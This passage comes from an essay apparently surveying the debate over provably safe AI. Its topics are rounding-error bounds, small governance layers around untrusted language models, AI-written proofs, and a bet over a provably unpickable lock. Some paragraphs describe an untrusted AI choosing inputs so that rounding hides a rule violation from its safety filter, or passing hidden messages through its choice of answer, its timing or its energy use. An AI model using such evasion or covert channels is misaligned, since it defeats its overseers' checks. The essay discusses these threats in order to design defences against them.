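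0.01 × 2^100 ≈ 1.3 × 10^28.

A bound this wide permits any output at all, so it can't establish anything about safety.

Omohundro agreed that intervals can be much too wide and gave the example of x − x, where x lies between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but a simple method treats the two copies of x as independent and returns [−1, 1]. Splitting the range into ten equal pieces narrows the result to [−0.1, 0.1]. This works well for one input, but doing it for 1,000 inputs gives 10^1000 combinations. More sophisticated methods track how the values depend on each other, but the commenter pointed out that tracking every dependence takes exponential time.

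The commenter concluded that anyone who wants useful bounds must assume that rounding errors are not adversarial but behave like random noise and mostly cancel. A million errors of up to e each could total 1,000,000e in the worst case, but if they are independent and average zero, they typically total less than about 1,000e.

The commenter found the assumption reasonable but thought that people do depend on it. An adversary who controlled the order of additions might be able to steer a language model dangerously. Szász and colleagues showed that changing the order can reverse the answers of a small network designed for that purpose. Their experiment doesn't test ordinary large models, so the claim about those is a judgement.

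Omohundro's answer was to have the AI produce a simple program or control rule, together with a safety proof, instead of trying to bound the language model. In his view, an AI that can't do this should not act in a dangerous setting. The commenter replied that applying this to every potentially dangerous use would make such systems "cripplingly uncompetitive".

### A small layer around an untrusted model

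A governance layer that treats the language model as untrusted doesn't need any assumption about the model's rounding errors, because its theorem covers every action the model could propose, even if an adversary controlled those errors. If a rounding error turns a request for a 100-dollar refund into one for 900 dollars, the layer checks the 900-dollar request against the same rules.

By contrast, it would be unsafe to treat the layer's own rounding errors as random, because the untrusted model may choose the numbers that go into the calculation. An AI that knew the safety filter's code could search for a command like the one in the 32-bit example, where rounding hid a violation.

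Assuming the worst-case rounding error is usually practical for the layer, because it performs few operations and the intervals therefore grow little. In the audited robot and in HELIX's monitor, the margins needed for rounding were too small to matter in practice. The objection about language models therefore doesn't apply to a small layer with simple arithmetic.

The problem does carry over if the layer contains a large neural network of its own. Murray's certifier could prove nothing about even small image classifiers in 16-bit arithmetic, and a gate that uses a second language model to judge each action has the whole problem again. If the layer shares a graphics processor with the untrusted model, the model's workload might also affect the order of the layer's additions. Running the layer on a separate processor, with a fixed order of additions, avoids this.

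A theorem about permitted actions also leaves the AI free to choose among them, and it could use that choice to send a hidden message. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the AI's answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so it conveys at most one bit of information. If k answers are acceptable, the limit is log₂(k + 1) bits. With 1,000 acceptable delivery schedules, each choice could carry almost 10 bits. A commenter pointed out that the AI might also send information through its response time or energy use, which a proof about the answer alone would not cover.

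### What AI-written proofs change

Goldhaber and Omohundro reported in August 2024 that many researchers in the field expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with PhDs within about two years. In November 2026, the news site Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked with the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

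Writing proofs is therefore a much smaller obstacle than when the dispute began. This supports the proponents' forecast, but it doesn't answer Dickson, who had also expected AI to help with proofs and thought modelling and specification were the harder problems. Mathematical statements such as the Riemann hypothesis are about objects that mathematicians can define exactly, but whether the robot's wheels slip depends on the floor, and a proof can't replace measuring it.

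Software lies in between, since a program is an exact object but someone has to specify what it should do. *GSAI Seminar March 2026* (Lummis, 2026) announces a talk by Theodore Ehrenborg on benchmarks for this work and notes that the techniques behind the most impressive mathematical proofs don't apply directly to software. The later talk titled *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) gives success rates for AI that writes programs along with their proofs: 82 percent in Dafny, 44 percent in Rust and 27 percent in Lean. Those figures are a year old, and in the more recent tests by Browne and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 proved that all 30 of its graphics programs matched their references bit for bit.

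For governance layers, AI-written proofs may help most with the arithmetic. Rounding proofs like those for HELIX's monitor and Sargsyan's error budget are long, and each covers only one program. If AI can write them easily, developers have less excuse for stopping at a proof over the real numbers. Requiring a new proof with each plan an AI proposes, as Omohundro recommends, also becomes more practical.

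A commenter with experience in cryptography warned Goldhaber and Omohundro that cryptographers have often proved a design secure and later found that either the proof or their definition of "secure" was wrong. Computer checking catches most errors in proofs but not bad definitions, so the warning still applies. AI that writes proofs quickly can also produce many correct theorems about the wrong property.

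AI might help with definitions and models too. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft parts of a world model and look for surprising consequences, while people audit the result. Dickson thought AI would have to be superintelligent to give disruptive help with modelling, so that help would come too late. Pan and colleagues' game-playing system partly supports both views. It wrote models good enough to prove theorems about unfamiliar games, but some of those models left out important moves.

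### The remaining disagreements

Neither side believes that a proof about a model is an unconditional proof about the world. Dalrymple and colleagues want formal proofs alongside testing and other methods, and so does Hatfield-Dodds. They disagree mainly about how many important dangers can be modelled with bounds that are both true and narrow enough to be useful. Hatfield-Dodds calls the claim that such bounds are feasible "risible". That is too pessimistic for small machines and permission gates, for which several projects have proved useful properties. None of those proofs extends to new viruses or to the persuasion of people, where Dickson's doubts are strongest.

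Proponents also disagree with each other about what a proof is for. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it essential against a capable adversary. One researcher who works on Guaranteed Safe AI compares it to a few slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that other slices may cover, and adds that "guaranteed" is then a misnomer. Ammann doesn't accept that researcher's comparison.

The dispute also covers how much useful work a governance layer would block. A layer that permits only provably safe actions may block so much that companies choose a less restricted competitor. One commenter asked Ammann what fraction of economically valuable work the method could cover. That fraction matters as much to the proposal's prospects as any theorem, and it probably differs greatly between a power grid and an office assistant.

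Goldhaber and Omohundro proposed designing a mechanical lock that could be proved impossible to pick, which led to a bet. Hatfield-Dodds bet that nobody would attempt the design or that the lock would fail, and someone who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* took the other side. The lock is a good test case because it is small and physical, and because its proof would depend on what counts as picking. For example, a reader asked whether the definition would include an electronic key that senses pressure and adjusts its shape.

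They agreed that the design had to be verified by the end of 2026 and that someone would have to make at least three matching copies of the lock. The co-author later put the chance of success below 10 percent, because no relevant project had started in the previous six months. If nobody tries, Hatfield-Dodds will win the bet, but we still won't know whether such a lock is possible.
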